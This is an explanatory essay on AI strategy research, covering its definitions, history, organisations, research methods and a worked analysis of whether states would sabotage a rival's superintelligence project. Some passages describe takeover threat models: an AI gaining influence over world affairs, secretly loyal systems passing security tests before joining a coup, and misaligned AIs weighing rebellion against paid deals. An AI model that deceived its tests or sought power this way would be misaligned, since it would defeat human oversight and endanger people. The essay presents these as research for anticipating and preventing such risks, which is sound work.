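# AI strategy research: what it covers, who does it and how it chooses problems

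## What AI strategy research is and where it came from

AI strategy research is the study of how humanity can best manage the transition to a world with advanced artificial intelligence, and of which high-level goals governments, companies and others should pursue on the way. The first half of that definition comes from *Personal thoughts on careers in AI policy and strategy* by Carrick Flynn (2017), who then managed the AI strategy programme at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a research group at the University of Oxford. Flynn adapted the wording from two other researchers, Allan Dafoe and Luke Muehlhauser, and added that the subject has political, economic, military, governance and ethical sides. He asked, for example, whether a country should want a national AI laboratory. Estimating what such a laboratory would cost is ordinary policy analysis, but whether anyone should want it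 depends on how rival states would respond and who would end up controlling the results. Flynn thought that nobody yet had a good answer, and that a wrong first step would be hard to take back because an arms race is much easier to start than to stop. He has since marked the post as no longer endorsed, and its career advice dates from 2017, but the definition is still serviceable.

In this field, "AI strategy" is closer to nuclear strategy than to the phrase's two more common meanings. In business it means a company's plan for adopting AI tools, and a government's "national AI strategy" is usually a plan for building up AI research and industry at home. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that states now need a strategy for superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, just as they once needed nuclear strategies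 to survive. It proposes a version of nuclear deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. A state that made an aggressive bid for sole dominance in AI could expect its rivals to sabotage the project, and that expectation should deter all states from trying.

Other writers define the field differently. 80,000 Hours' *Guide to working in AI policy and strategy*, from a nonprofit that gives career advice, treats AI strategy as the part of AI policy that deals with big-picture questions, such as whether a few actors or many should have advanced AI. It then mostly includes AI strategy in "long-term AI policy". *Framing AI strategy* (Stein-Perlman, 2023) defines the field by its goal. It describes strategy as research that informs interventions, and AI strategy as the part of that research that aims to make AI go better. A history of arms races that helps nobody choose what to do would not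 count under this definition, but it would under Flynn's looser one. The choice of definition therefore affects which work belongs to the field and how many people are counted as working in it.

### The basic terms

Transformative AI is AI that changes society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. The definition is based on effects, so a system could qualify without resembling a human mind. AI governance means the norms, laws, processes and institutions that shape how people develop and use AI, and the work of creating them. AI strategy is about which outcomes are worth aiming for, and governance provides many of the means of reaching them, though the same people often work on both.

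An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of some other catastrophe that would permanently destroy most of humanity's potential. Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority, because most of the people who will ever live may not have been born yet. Many of the field's early researchers held some version of this view, and many belonged to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good. People can have good reason to do this research without accepting longtermism or belonging to the movement, since someone who cares only about people alive today has enough reason to study a technology that might kill them or give a small group permanent power over them.

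A field is pre-paradigmatic when its members have not yet agreed on its central concepts, questions and methods. The term comes from Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science, who used "paradigm" for the shared framework that lets scientists work on detailed problems without arguing over first principles. Flynn considered AI strategy pre-paradigmatic and blamed its slow progress largely on that. The last term to define is FTE, or full-time equivalent, which is the work of one person employed full time. Two people who each spend half their working week on strategy make one FTE.

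### Lists of questions, 2012 to 2015

Much of the field's early literature consists of lists. In April 2012 Luke Muehlhauser was running the Singularity Institute, a small Californian nonprofit that soon renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Its researchers hoped to work out how to build "Friendly AI", a very capable system whose goals would be safe for humanity. In *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012), a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, Muehlhauser listed 25 strategic questions in no particular order and invited readers to pick out the easy ones.

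Some of the 25 questions are about forecasting, such as which methods can predict technological development and how suddenly an AI's abilities might take off. Others are about what to speed up and what to leave alone, such as whether to push on whole brain emulation (running a detailed copy of a human brain on a computer). Muehlhauser wanted to know how to lower the risk of an AI arms race and which open problems were too dangerous to discuss in public. He also asked whether people worried about AI could learn from Eric Drexler's dealings with the US government over nanotechnology. Several questions are about money and recruits, and one is about how much strategy work is worth compared with direct progress on the problem. The final question is whether other fields have a science or art of strategy that researchers could simply copy.

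The list also shows that in 2012 its author pictured a small, well-meaning team building Friendly AI, and saw much of strategy as questions about that team: how to be sure of its altruism, how much it must spend on security, and how hard it would be to stabilise the world so that the team could work slowly. Only two of the 25 questions explicitly mention governments.

Within two years, researchers had written papers on some of these questions. MIRI's *2013 in review strategic and expository research* (2014) separates strategic research from Friendly AI research and includes Katja Grace's study of algorithmic progress in six domains, which is relevant to forecasting. It also lists "Racing to the Precipice" by Stuart Armstrong and colleagues, which uses a simple game-theoretic model to study the arms race question. In the model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI, and each can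 go faster by skimping on safety. Adding teams raises the danger, and so does giving them more information about one another's capabilities. The second result suggests that openness could make a race more dangerous, although the model is too simple to settle the question for real laboratories or states.

Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who founded and directed FHI, brought the subject to many more readers with *Superintelligence* in 2014. He argued that an AI far more capable than humans might gain control over the future, and that humanity would therefore need to know how to control such a system before anyone built one. In the chapter on "the strategic picture", he asks in what order humanity should want powerful technologies to arrive, and whether it can speed up the protective ones relative to the dangerous ones, which he calls differential technological development. He left most of these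 questions open, and wrote that with so much still unclear, analysis of the strategic situation was itself unusually valuable. Brundage (2015) reviewed the book for the academic journal *Futures* in *Taking superintelligence seriously*, and listed "responsible innovation", an established topic in science policy, among the review's keywords.

Grace led a weekly online reading group on the book for MIRI and ended her posts with ideas for further research. *Superintelligence 8* (2014) covers the chapter on the abilities an AI would need to take over the world, and almost all of its research ideas came from a later list by Muehlhauser. They are narrower than the questions of 2012. One is to develop measures of specific cognitive abilities. Another is to find out whether systems can be good at predicting economies but bad at predicting astronomical events, which would be evidence against a single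 general capacity for prediction. A third is to describe concrete ways an AI could gain influence over world affairs.

*Project guide* sets out a method for the project on paths to influence. A researcher should collect candidate mechanisms from experts, online discussions and fiction, investigate how plausible each one is, leave out any that would be hazardous to publish, and write up the rest in academic form. Grace and Muehlhauser hoped that specific scenarios would make prevention easier to plan and the risk easier to take seriously. Grace's post quotes the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who questioned the premise that greater intelligence brings greater power. He pointed out that a much larger growth in brain size came before humans appeared and brought no comparable gain in power. Spelling out the mechanisms is a fair way to test that objection, because it replaces a vague appeal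 to intelligence with claims about hacking, persuasion or money that specialists can examine.

In January 2015 a workshop discussed multipolar scenarios, futures in which many actors have powerful AI and none dominates. *List of multipolar research projects*, from AI Impacts, a small research project that Grace led, records the suggestions and marks as "concrete" those more likely to come with specific questions and feasible methods. Seven of the nine projects on how such a world might come about are marked concrete. One of them would examine whether progress in ordinary software development is smooth or jumpy and how far ahead the leading team tends to be. The participants had far less idea of how to study what a multipolar world would be like, and only one of the thirteen projects on that question is marked concrete as a whole.

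One of the unmarked projects is to work out what happens to democracy when resources can quickly be turned into new agents, since one vote per person might then be unstable. Years later, Cold Takes' *Transformative AI issues not just misalignment an overview* raises the same problem with the question of whether people should be free to make as many copies as they like of entities that will predictably vote a certain way.

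Daniel Dewey brought some order to the lists in October 2015. Dewey (2015), in *Three areas of research on the superintelligence control problem*, an introduction for students, sorted the work by the kind of question it tries to answer:

- Technical foresight asks what properties superintelligent machines could have, as precisely as anyone can say in advance.
- Strategy asks how society can best reduce the risk of losing control of them.
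- System design asks how to build machines that are reliable and have the right values, or how to contain machines that might not.

Foresight work identifies the risks strategists need to plan for, and design work shows which options engineers could deliver. Strategy work can in turn show which foresight and design questions matter most. Dewey wanted more strategic work because, he said, it was not yet clear how society could best reduce the risk. His 2015 scheme ties strategy to a single danger, loss of control. In a later talk, *Potential risks from advanced AI*, he described "strategic risks" as those that arise from how major actors react to the prospect of such AI and how they choose to use it, and he thought effective altruists had given these less emphasis. Under that description, a perfectly controllable AI can still be dangerous if a government uses it to dominate others or starts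 a war to stop a rival from getting it first.

### Organisations, 2017 to 2026

By September 2017 FHI was recruiting for "AI macrostrategy" posts. Macrostrategy is the broadest part of strategy research, the search for large considerations that could change the overall priorities. FHI hoped its programme would become the first of perhaps several groups where strategy researchers worked together. In Flynn's sample of important topics, states had moved from the margin of the subject to its centre. The sample covers international trust, the prevention of great-power war, the dynamics of arms races and the design of institutions for governing advanced AI, and it includes little about a lone, well-meaning team.

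The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) grew out of this work at FHI in 2018, with Dafoe as its director, and left the university in 2021 to become an independent nonprofit. Its name uses "governance" where FHI's programme had used "strategy". Outside FHI, Aird compiled another list of questions, *Crucial questions for longtermists*, in 2020 for the research group Convergence Analysis, to serve as a kind of research agenda and a structured reading list. Aird noted that longtermism and existential risk had attracted much attention, talent and funding over the previous decade.

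FHI closed in April 2024, after years of friction with Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, which had frozen its hiring and fundraising in 2020. The Global Priorities Institute, another Oxford group, which worked on how to rank the world's problems, has since closed too. Macrostrategy research continued outside the university at Forethought, which Max Dalton, Will MacAskill, Tom Davidson and Amrit Sidhu-Brar started in mid-2024 and launched publicly in March 2025. Forethought took FHI as one of its models and said it intended to stay small. Its founders argue that AI capable of speeding up research could produce a century of technological progress in a few years, and that the world would then face a series of hard-to-reverse decisions about new weapons, AI-enabled dictatorship, resources in space and the moral status of digital beings. They tend to think that problems other than keeping AI under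 human control receive too little attention.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda from May 2025, is more pessimistic. It starts from the belief that the default course of AI development is highly likely to end in catastrophe, possibly extinction. It sets out four high-level scenarios and a catalogue of governance questions, with loss of control, misuse, great-power war and lasting authoritarian rule as the main dangers. Forethought's programme covers many of the same dangers, but its founders want research into what a very good future would require, whereas the agenda focuses on avoiding the worst outcomes.

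In April 2026, 80,000 Hours published *Macrostrategy research*, a career guide that covers the skills the work takes and how to test one's fit, and names eleven organisations where someone might do it. Forethought is its clearest example. Several of the others do macrostrategy only as a sideline, such as Redwood Research, which works mainly on controlling and aligning AI systems. 80,000 Hours also argues that the work has been influential. It traces the idea that AI systems might deserve moral consideration to Bostrom and his fellow researcher Carl Shulman, and notes that the AI company Anthropic now has "AI welfare" on its agenda. This account is plausible, but it comes from an organisation that recommends the career, and the idea might have surfaced without Bostrom and Shulman. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that macrostrategists' conclusions are hard to check because the systems they theorise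 about often do not exist yet. It also found that the work still had no single agreed name, more than eight years after FHI advertised its posts, and it warns job-seekers that many of the places that do it will not call it macrostrategy.

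## What the field covers and where it stops

In *Personal thoughts on careers in AI policy and strategy*, Flynn defined AI strategy research and the carrying out of AI policy, and put nothing between them. Jade Leung, who commented on his draft, asked where that left the research that compares policy mechanisms before anyone lobbies for one. Clarke (2022), in *The longtermist AI governance landscape*, fills the gap with a spectrum that runs from foundational to applied work:

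- Strategy research looks for high-level goals that would clearly raise the odds of a good outcome from advanced AI.
- Tactics research looks for plans that would achieve those goals.
- Policy development turns a plan into a precise request, in wording that suits the people who would have to adopt it.
- Policy advocacy is the work of persuading those people, which includes finding out whom to ask and when.
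- Implementation is what civil servants or company staff do to put the policy into practice.

Clarke describes longtermist AI governance, the part of AI governance whose practitioners worry about AI's very long-term effects. Only the top of the list is strategy research in the strict sense, though many of the organisations that do it also do tactics research. Field-building, which means bringing in new people or making those already in the field more effective, has no clear place on the spectrum.

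### One idea, five steps

Forethought's work on AI-enabled coups covers most of the spectrum. At the strategy end, the question is whether preventing such coups should be a goal at all. In Forethought's paper *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that it should. Coups have usually needed many human supporters, and the paper describes three ways advanced AI could remove that need. Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to them. The people running an AI project could give its AI systems secret loyalties, so that military robots pass their security tests and later take part in a coup. Or a few senior insiders could keep the best systems for weapons design, planning, persuasion and hacking to themselves until they were strong enough to stage a coup.

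Davidson and his co-authors also do tactics research in the same paper, proposing that AI developers audit their systems for secret loyalties and that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. To turn the audit into a policy, someone must decide who carries it out, how much access the auditor gets and what happens when a system fails the audit. Forethought planned to produce policy proposals and technical agendas for such audits in 2026. It was already doing a form of advocacy by advising staff at leading AI companies on the risks it had described. Implementation would begin when a company's own staff ran the audits on new models and had the authority to hold a model back.

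The steps overlap a good deal in practice. A commenter on Forethought's fundraising page asked what evidence established how likely the different coup threats were, and how anyone could test whether the safeguards reduce them. Those are questions for strategy and tactics research, and they were still open while Forethought was advising companies. Advising that early is defensible if the threat could arrive soon, but it means the advice is based on plausible mechanisms rather than measured risks. Clarke also expected later steps to inform earlier ones, since advocates learn things that change the proposal. One reader of the 2022 post doubted that any idea in AI governance had yet gone through every step.

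### Why a narrow question can be strategic

Within strategy research, Clarke separates targeted from exploratory work. A targeted study answers one question to help with another that the researcher already has in mind. For example, an estimate of how much computation the human brain performs may help predict when transformative AI will arrive, and that timing affects which goals are worth pursuing. An exploratory study starts with a looser purpose. Someone who investigates China's industrial policy can expect the results to help with several strategic questions without knowing which ones.

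A question is strategic because of what its answer would change, whether it is broad or narrow. Clarke thinks people easily mistake strategy research for broad research. How the performance of neural networks changes as they grow is a broad question, and how it changes for large language models is a narrower one. Likewise, a researcher can ask how much existential risk advanced AI poses in general, or how much comes from AI agents that seek influence. The brain estimate is a single number, but it could change priorities. If it suggests that transformative AI is close, slowly building a large field of experts looks less promising, and if it suggests that transformative AI is very far off, longtermist AI governance should probably have a lower priority altogether.

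Clarke recommends narrow questions, especially to junior researchers, because such questions tend to be more tractable. However, using their answers to make a decision requires more assumptions. For example, an estimate of the brain's computation helps predict AI timelines only if machines need roughly as much computation as brains do.

### Dafoe's clusters

Clarke sorts work by how close it is to a decision. Allan Dafoe had earlier sorted it by subject, in a draft that Flynn quoted in an endnote in 2017. Dafoe named four clusters and explained them by comparison with building a new city:

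- The technical landscape covers the inputs and constraints, such as the price and strength of steel.
- AI politics covers the competing motives of developers, residents and businesses, and how they might cooperate.
- AI governance asks which infrastructure, laws and norms would make the best city, and proposes master plans.
- AI policy writes the actual policies for building it.

*AI Governance* (Dafoe 2018), the published version and a research agenda for the new centre at Oxford, has only three clusters. It drops AI policy as a cluster and renames the governance cluster "ideal governance". It uses "AI governance" as the name of the whole field, with a definition almost identical to the one Flynn had given for AI strategy research a year before, which helps explain much of the later confusion between the two terms. The chapter on the technical landscape still refers to a later study of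 policy, as in the older plan.

The agenda has three parts. The technical part includes AI safety and forecasting AI progress, the political part ranges from inequality and surveillance to arms races, and the part on ideal governance covers values, institutions and positive visions of the future. Dafoe brought policy back as a fourth heading in his slides from the following year, *AI Strategy, Policy, and Governance* (2019), and defined it as translating long-term goals into concrete near-term actions. His example was the windfall clause, a commitment by AI companies to share profits above a very high threshold, say a trillion dollars a year, with all of humanity. Clarke puts tools for distributing the benefits of AI under tactics research, so Dafoe's policy heading includes some of the work between strategy and implementation that Flynn's terms left out.

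### Eight ways of doing the research

A field can also be described by the work its researchers do. AI Safety Fundamentals, a team at the education nonprofit BlueDot Impact, lists eight approaches on a careers page, roughly from most empirical to most conceptual. The team warns that its advice is based mostly on one person's interpretation of informal conversations and scattered sources, and that it has probably missed some approaches.

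Monitoring is the study of current developments in areas relevant to AI. Its best-known product is still an older map of the semiconductor supply chain by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank in Washington. Historical work looks for precedents. For example, Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) examines the international organisation that states founded in the 1960s to run communications satellites.

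Feasibility studies assess whether a proposal could work technically, politically, legally or economically. In *Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?* (2026), published by Forethought, Avi Parrack argues that the United States could probably slow down and keep its lead. He estimates that it has about nine times as much computing power for AI as China, and he thinks this matters more than a lead of a few months. AI Safety Fundamentals lists research on whether AI companies could regulate themselves without breaking antitrust law as strategy, while Clarke's spectrum places research on the tension between competition law and cooperation under tactics. The AI Safety Fundamentals team acknowledges that such work can look like tactics, but includes it because strategy researchers often do it and need the results.

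Technical forecasting tries to anticipate advances in AI. In *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (2026), James Tillman of Forethought examines what happens when a trained model can use more computation on a task, for example by writing longer chains of reasoning. Developers might train a model on tasks with at most 100,000 tokens (fragments of words) of reasoning each. There is fairly good evidence, he says, that early reasoning models gained nothing from going beyond such a limit, but some recent ones keep improving well past it. Tillman calls this continued improvement compute extrapolation. He measures it by the multiple of N at which performance stops rising, where N is set so that 99% of training computation went to tasks that used no more than N each. If that multiple is in the thousands, a safety test run with an ordinary amount of computation cannot show the limits of what the same model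 could do for someone willing to use far more.

Researchers who study late-stage scenarios imagine a point shortly before a major advance in AI and consider what would happen next, or what people should do. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on governing the AI systems that companies use internally, describes a scenario in which an executive and a few trusted researchers get unrestricted access to their company's next system and, without oversight, gradually start using it to gather power for themselves. The research agenda of MIRI's Technical Governance Team is also based on scenarios.

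Developing strategy means proposing a high-level plan, and it draws on all the other approaches. In *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), another paper on Forethought's list, Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt propose speeding up the development of AI tools that improve human judgement, help groups to coordinate or address specific dangers. This applies Bostrom's idea of differential technological development to AI. They concede that background progress in AI limits how much anyone can speed up this work, but think even small speed-ups could be decisive.

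Risk assessment estimates how likely various AI catastrophes are. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes a mechanism that could lead to one. Governments depend on soldiers and police, who can refuse orders or stand aside while others overthrow the government. This gives rulers a reason not to harm the population too much. AI could weaken that reason by doing much of the work of soldiers and police, and by helping a state predict protests and stop them before they have any effect. Readers still have to judge how probable this is, but they can assess a specific mechanism rather than a general fear of losing control.

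The last approach is macrostrategy, which includes work such as *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025). The paper argues that AI could bring a century of technological progress in a few years, and that humanity cannot always leave the resulting decisions to future AI systems. It suggests, for example, that a company or country with a temporary lead could make it permanent by filing broad patents on an unprecedented scale, or by shaping regulation while it still has the influence to do so.

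### Four hard cases

The definitions agree on how to classify Bostrom and a clerk who enforces a regulation, but differ on the cases below. Clarke and AI Safety Fundamentals discuss some of these cases, and the remaining classifications follow from the wording of each definition.

| Case | Flynn: how to manage the transition | Clarke: which goals to pursue | Stein-Perlman: what informs interventions | AI Safety Fundamentals: eight approaches |
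|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map of the chip supply chain | Yes, if it is about the transition to advanced AI | Yes | If someone can act on it | Yes, as monitoring |
| Forecast of AI timelines | Yes | Yes | If the date affects a choice | Yes, as technical forecasting |
| A company's safety policy | No, it is implementation | No, it is implementation | No, though research behind it may count | No, though research behind it may count |
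| Paper on the moral status of AI | Yes, as an ethical question | If it could change the goals | If someone can act on it | Yes, as macrostrategy |

Clarke classes CSET's chip map as strategy research, even though CSET mostly does tactics research, policy development and advocacy. AI Safety Fundamentals says the map arguably established chip-making "chokepoints" as a way to reduce the risks of AI. But a commenter on Clarke's post pointed out that very few people at CSET work on these issues for longtermist reasons, and Clarke agreed. Defining the field by motive would therefore leave out most of the people who made one of its most useful products. Any count of the field would be larger if it included people whose work is useful to it, whatever their motive.

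Whether work on timelines counts as strategy depends on the definition. *A summary of current work in AI governance*, a 2023 survey of the field, puts forecasting and expert surveys under strategy. Under Stein-Perlman's stricter definition, a forecast also has to help somebody make a decision. The commenter on Forethought's fundraising page raised this difficulty about a paper by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson on whether AI could cause runaway progress in AI software. One of the paper's key estimates, of how much research effort improves computer vision, ranges from 0.8 to 2.4. In the paper's model, runaway progress happens only above a threshold that falls within this range. Such an estimate may justify preparing for fast progress, but a government cannot use it to determine whether fast progress will come. If the field requires its forecasts to inform action, forecasters have to name the decisions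 that depend on their results.

No version of strategy research includes a company's safety policy itself, but it is much less clear whether research on what the policy should contain belongs to the field. OpenAI, for example, describes its Model Spec as its formal framework for how its models should behave (*Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, 2026). In Forethought's *What should go in a model spec?*, Tillman proposes criteria for writing such a document and considers whether a model should be so honest that it always tells children the truth about Santa. Tillman's piece falls somewhere between tactics and policy development on Clarke's spectrum, but Forethought labels it macrostrategy. The 2023 survey puts companies' decisions in a separate category, industry-focused governance. Counting everyone who drafts and applies company policies as a strategy researcher would make the field look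 much larger, even though no more people would be studying which goals the companies should have.

Work on the moral status of AI examines whether AI systems could matter for their own sake, as people and many animals do. It fits the ethical side of Flynn's definition and could go under values and principles in Dafoe's 2018 agenda. It also clearly passes Clarke's test, which is whether the answer could change the goals, since a good outcome for humans might be terrible for billions of digital beings. Purely philosophical work is harder to place. Forethought files MacAskill's *The Saturation View* under macrostrategy, though it presents a theory of population ethics, the study of how to compare possible populations. The theory responds to the fact that most existing theories favor a universe filled with endless copies of whatever they rate best. It might one day affect what people aim for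 after advanced AI arrives, but so might nearly any work in ethics. If that were enough for inclusion, the field would have hardly any boundary on its philosophical side.

### The wider scope since 2025

By June 2026 Forethought's list had grown to 74 items, on subjects that few people would have expected under "AI strategy" ten years earlier. Some of the change is in emphasis, since Dafoe's 2018 agenda already named lasting totalitarian rule as one of its four sources of catastrophic risk. The work on coups develops that worry by asking how a very small group could seize power even in an established democracy.

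Research on the character of AI models is a clearer addition to the field. Character here means how obedient, honest, cooperative or altruistic a system is, and in what circumstances. MacAskill and Davidson (2026) begin *The importance of AI character* by noting that OpenAI's Model Spec and a similar document for Anthropic's model Claude have drawn attention to whether AI should be obedient or ethical. One reason they give for working on character now is that early choices tend to limit later ones (path-dependence). Tillman examines this in *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* (2026), arguing that training data, company routines, users' habits and public expectations could carry today's choices over into much more capable models.

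Forethought also researches how humans could make deals with AI systems that turn out to have the wrong goals. In *Risk-Averse AIs*, Elliott Thornley and MacAskill propose training systems to value each extra unit of resources less than the one before. Suppose a system values resources by their square root. A rebellion with a one-in-ten chance of winning 100 units is worth 0.1 × √100 = 1 to it, and a guaranteed payment of 4 units is worth √4 = 2, so it accepts the payment. A system that valued every unit equally would rebel, because the rebellion would be worth 0.1 × 100 = 10 to it and the payment only 4. The proposal depends on developers instilling the right attitude to risk in a system after failing to give it the right goals, and Thornley and MacAskill are cautiously optimistic that this can be done. The system would also need a reason to believe that humans will pay. To provide one,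 Lukas Finnveden, Mia Taylor and Max Dalton have drafted an honesty policy for AI companies, which later models could find in their training data.

*Forethought*, a page where the research training programme MATS advertises mentoring by Forethought staff, lists acausal trade as a possible topic. Acausal trade is cooperation between agents who cannot communicate or affect one another, where each acts on a prediction of what the other would do.

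Space is on the same list. Parrack and Moorhouse think data centres in orbit are unlikely to reach a meaningful scale before 2030 but could eventually get cheaper energy than any on Earth if launch costs fall far enough. In a podcast for Forethought in November 2026, Parrack and Davidson discussed why the rocket company SpaceX could give the United States about 99% of the world's launch capacity, whether the country could then shut its rivals out of space, and how that would affect nuclear deterrence. Parrack expects the United States to build the capability but hold back from using it. When 80,000 Hours' *Space governance* appeared, 400 to 500 people seemed to be working directly on the topic, but fewer than five were researching it from a longtermist perspective, together perhaps the equivalent of one full-time researcher.

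## Turning vague questions into ones that can be studied

Many of the questions on the field's early lists were too vague for anyone to start work on. In *Personal thoughts on careers in AI policy and strategy*, Flynn made up a name for the work of fixing this: disentanglement research. It takes a confused problem and separates it into defined questions that other people can study. He argued that progress in AI strategy depended on it, for three reasons:

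1. A good strategy for advanced AI requires answers to very large questions that nobody has defined well and that run into one another.
2. Very few people are good at separating such questions, and it is hard to tell in advance who they are.
3. Each success creates work for dozens or hundreds of other people, and policy recommendations should follow from what they find.

Flynn concluded that the shortage of people with this skill was holding back everyone else, including people who wanted to work on policy. He thought most of those people should wait.

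### How well the argument holds up

Ben Garfinkel, who commented on Flynn's draft, gave the example of an entangled question about how AI could plausibly develop and what each path would mean for policy. AI might improve steadily and piecemeal, as industrial technology did, or jump suddenly to systems better than humans at nearly everything. Robin Hanson, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Eric Drexler had each described a different path, but they had trouble explaining to one another what they meant. Garfinkel blamed some of this on vague terms such as "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) and "recursive self-improvement". He wanted a classification of scenarios that would let people say that a policy helps in scenarios A and B but not in C.

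The claim that few people can do this work has weaker support. Flynn based it on over a year of recruiting for FHI, his own failure at disentanglement, and watching more capable people struggle with it. He said good disentanglement is easy to recognise afterwards, but that only a record of past success predicts who will manage it. One commenter pointed out that a skill so easy to recognise should be easy to test, by setting a vague question and grading answers of a page or two. Without such a test, it is hard to know whether the skill is rare or most people have never tried to use it. Another commenter searched the FHI and MIRI websites for "disentanglement", found nothing, and asked for three examples. When a reader asked which existing discipline was nearest, Flynn said it was probably very good analytic philosophy, and suggested Thomas Schelling's work on nuclear strategy and Ronald Coase's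 in economics as models.

Flynn's conclusion also depends on a shortage of well-defined questions, which his three reasons do not establish. If there are already plenty of good unanswered questions, the field mainly needs people to answer them. Flynn reported in an endnote that some of his reviewers questioned how central disentanglement was. He thought the disagreement was about how many concrete questions were left and how much answering them would help. AI Impacts had marked several of its research projects as "concrete" two years earlier.

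Flynn states in a notice that he no longer endorses the post, but he gives no reason there, so the notice is little help in deciding which part of the argument to doubt. Three years after publication, a reader asked him how disentanglement was going and got no reply in the thread.

The strongest objection in the comments was to the method. AI strategy depends on how governments, companies and academic communities behave, and the commenter argued that people learn about complex organisations by studying them closely rather than by theorising from above. He wrote, from his own experience of medicine, that ten clever effective altruists could draw up a neat set of hypotheses about the medical establishment and someone with years of experience in it could refute them in minutes. He thought the field might need people with high-level experience of the relevant institutions more than it needed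 conceptual work. Such people are hard to find, so he suggested that researchers meanwhile work with these institutions, or inside them on less important issues.

Nobody in the thread answered him directly. Flynn had partly anticipated the point by also asking for people who know Chinese politics or have worked at a high level in policy, diplomacy and defence. Four years later Luke Muehlhauser, by then in charge of AI governance grants at the foundation Open Philanthropy, came closer to the commenter's view. In *A personal take on longtermist AI governance*, Muehlhauser (2021) advised most people who wanted to do this kind of research to work first in a key government or a leading AI company, and ideally in both. But people don't learn which facts about an institution matter for AI strategy just by working there. An official may know how a ministry makes decisions without knowing which decisions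 a strategist needs to predict.

### An example: would states sabotage a superintelligence project?

The deterrence theory of Hendrycks and colleagues is an example of what disentanglement can do. They argue that a state has reason to fear a rival's superintelligence project, because a rival that loses control of its AI endangers every country, and one that keeps control may be able to dominate the others. The state may therefore threaten sabotage, which could range from covert interference with the training of a model to physical attacks on data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues think the leading AI powers are already in this position, and they recommend ways of keeping it stable, such as building data centres far from cities.

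Their paper separates "tame" technical problems, which have clear boundaries and criteria for success, from "wicked" ones, which are open-ended and tend to produce new difficulties with each attempted solution. In deterrence, for example, preparing a cyberattack on a data centre is a tame problem, while deciding what would justify one is wicked. This distinction helps someone who wants to put the theory into practice, but it is less useful to a sceptic, who needs to know which steps the theory depends on.

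Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), supplied the steps. For simplicity, Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, treats the United States as the leader in AI, China as the possible saboteur, and each country as a single decision-maker. "ASI" is artificial superintelligence. He reduces the theory to three claims:

1. China will expect to lose almost all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence.
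2. If China expects that, it will sabotage American AI development to prevent it.
3. If China does so, the United States will back down rather than risk a world war.

He also defines the terms more exactly. China counts as losing almost all its power if the Communist Party falls or the country stops being a great power. Sabotage counts only if it delays American AI development by at least six months.

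Delaney draws two conclusions from the claims, and says responses to the original paper tended to confuse them. The descriptive conclusion is that sabotage, or the threat of it, will stop the United States from developing superintelligence alone. The normative conclusion is that the safest likely path is for both countries to advance slowly together under that threat, and that people should try to bring this about. Someone could accept the descriptive conclusion and still think the outcome too dangerous to encourage.

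Delaney does not say who should investigate each point, but most of them fall within an existing discipline:

| Question | Who could study it | Evidence they could use |
|---|---|---|
| Do China's leaders expect American superintelligence to threaten them? | Specialists in Chinese politics | Official writings, and how many influential people there doubt that language models can lead to superintelligence |
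| Could superintelligence overcome nuclear deterrence? | Nuclear engineers and military analysts | Whether an attack could disable every warhead, including those whose command systems have no network connection |
| Would sabotage cause a six-month delay? | Computer security researchers and data-centre engineers | How concentrated AI chips are, and whether training could move underground or be spread over many sites |
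| Would China attack a nuclear-armed rival's AI projects? | Historians and scholars of international relations | Past decisions for and against preventive attacks |
| Would the United States back down? | Political scientists | Opinion surveys, war games and past crises |
| Could each side check that the other had slowed down? | Arms-control and hardware specialists | Trials of verification methods |

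Nobody can test a future war directly, and some of these sources will be weak. Historical cases can support either side. Hendrycks and his co-authors note that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, which shows that states contemplate such attacks. But the United States never carried one out, so the case is also evidence of restraint. Delaney lists other reasons for doubt, including that there is no clear point at which an AI project becomes dangerous enough to attack. The United States could expand its computing power a little at a time and never give China an obvious moment to act. He answers that deterrence can work without a clear line. Russia does not know exactly which incursion would lead a NATO country to shoot down one of its aircraft, but it is still more cautious than it would be if incursions never had consequences.

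Much of the table requires the inside knowledge that Flynn's commenter wanted. Conceptual work cannot reveal what China's leaders believe about American AI. But a specialist in Chinese politics would have had little reason to study that question before somebody identified it as a step in an argument about superintelligence, so conceptual work and specialist research depend on each other.

Delaney puts the chance that China will expect to be disempowered at about 70%. If it does, he puts the chance of effective sabotage at about 60%, and the chance that the United States then backs down at about 60%. The chance of all three is therefore 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 25%. This falls to 15% if each estimate is ten percentage points too high, and rises to 39% if each is ten points too low.

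These are one person's guesses, but he wrote out the steps, so readers can check how they fit together. For example, Delaney describes the 25% as the chance that these dynamics slow AI development by at least six months. But under his definition, sabotage already implies a delay of that length, so the chance of a delay should be 0.7 × 0.6, or 42%, whether or not the United States then backs down. The definition also leaves out the case in which the threat works so well that China never has to attack, which is the main case a theory of deterrence should include.

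The normative conclusion depends on value judgements as well as predictions. Delaney compares a nuclear war resulting from sabotage, a negotiated slowdown and an unopposed American race. He values the slowdown and the race by multiplying the chance of solving alignment (getting AI systems to do reliably what their designers want) by the value of the future that would follow. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a good future is worth 1 whoever leads it, that nuclear war and a failure of alignment are both worth 0, and that the chance of solving alignment is 60% after a slowdown and 40% in a race. If *q* is the chance that sabotage leads to nuclear war instead of a slowdown, sabotage is worth (1 − *q*) × 0.6 and the race is worth 0.4, so sabotage is better only if *q* is below one third. Someone who values a future shared with China much less than one led by the United States would accept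 far less risk of war, or reject sabotage altogether.

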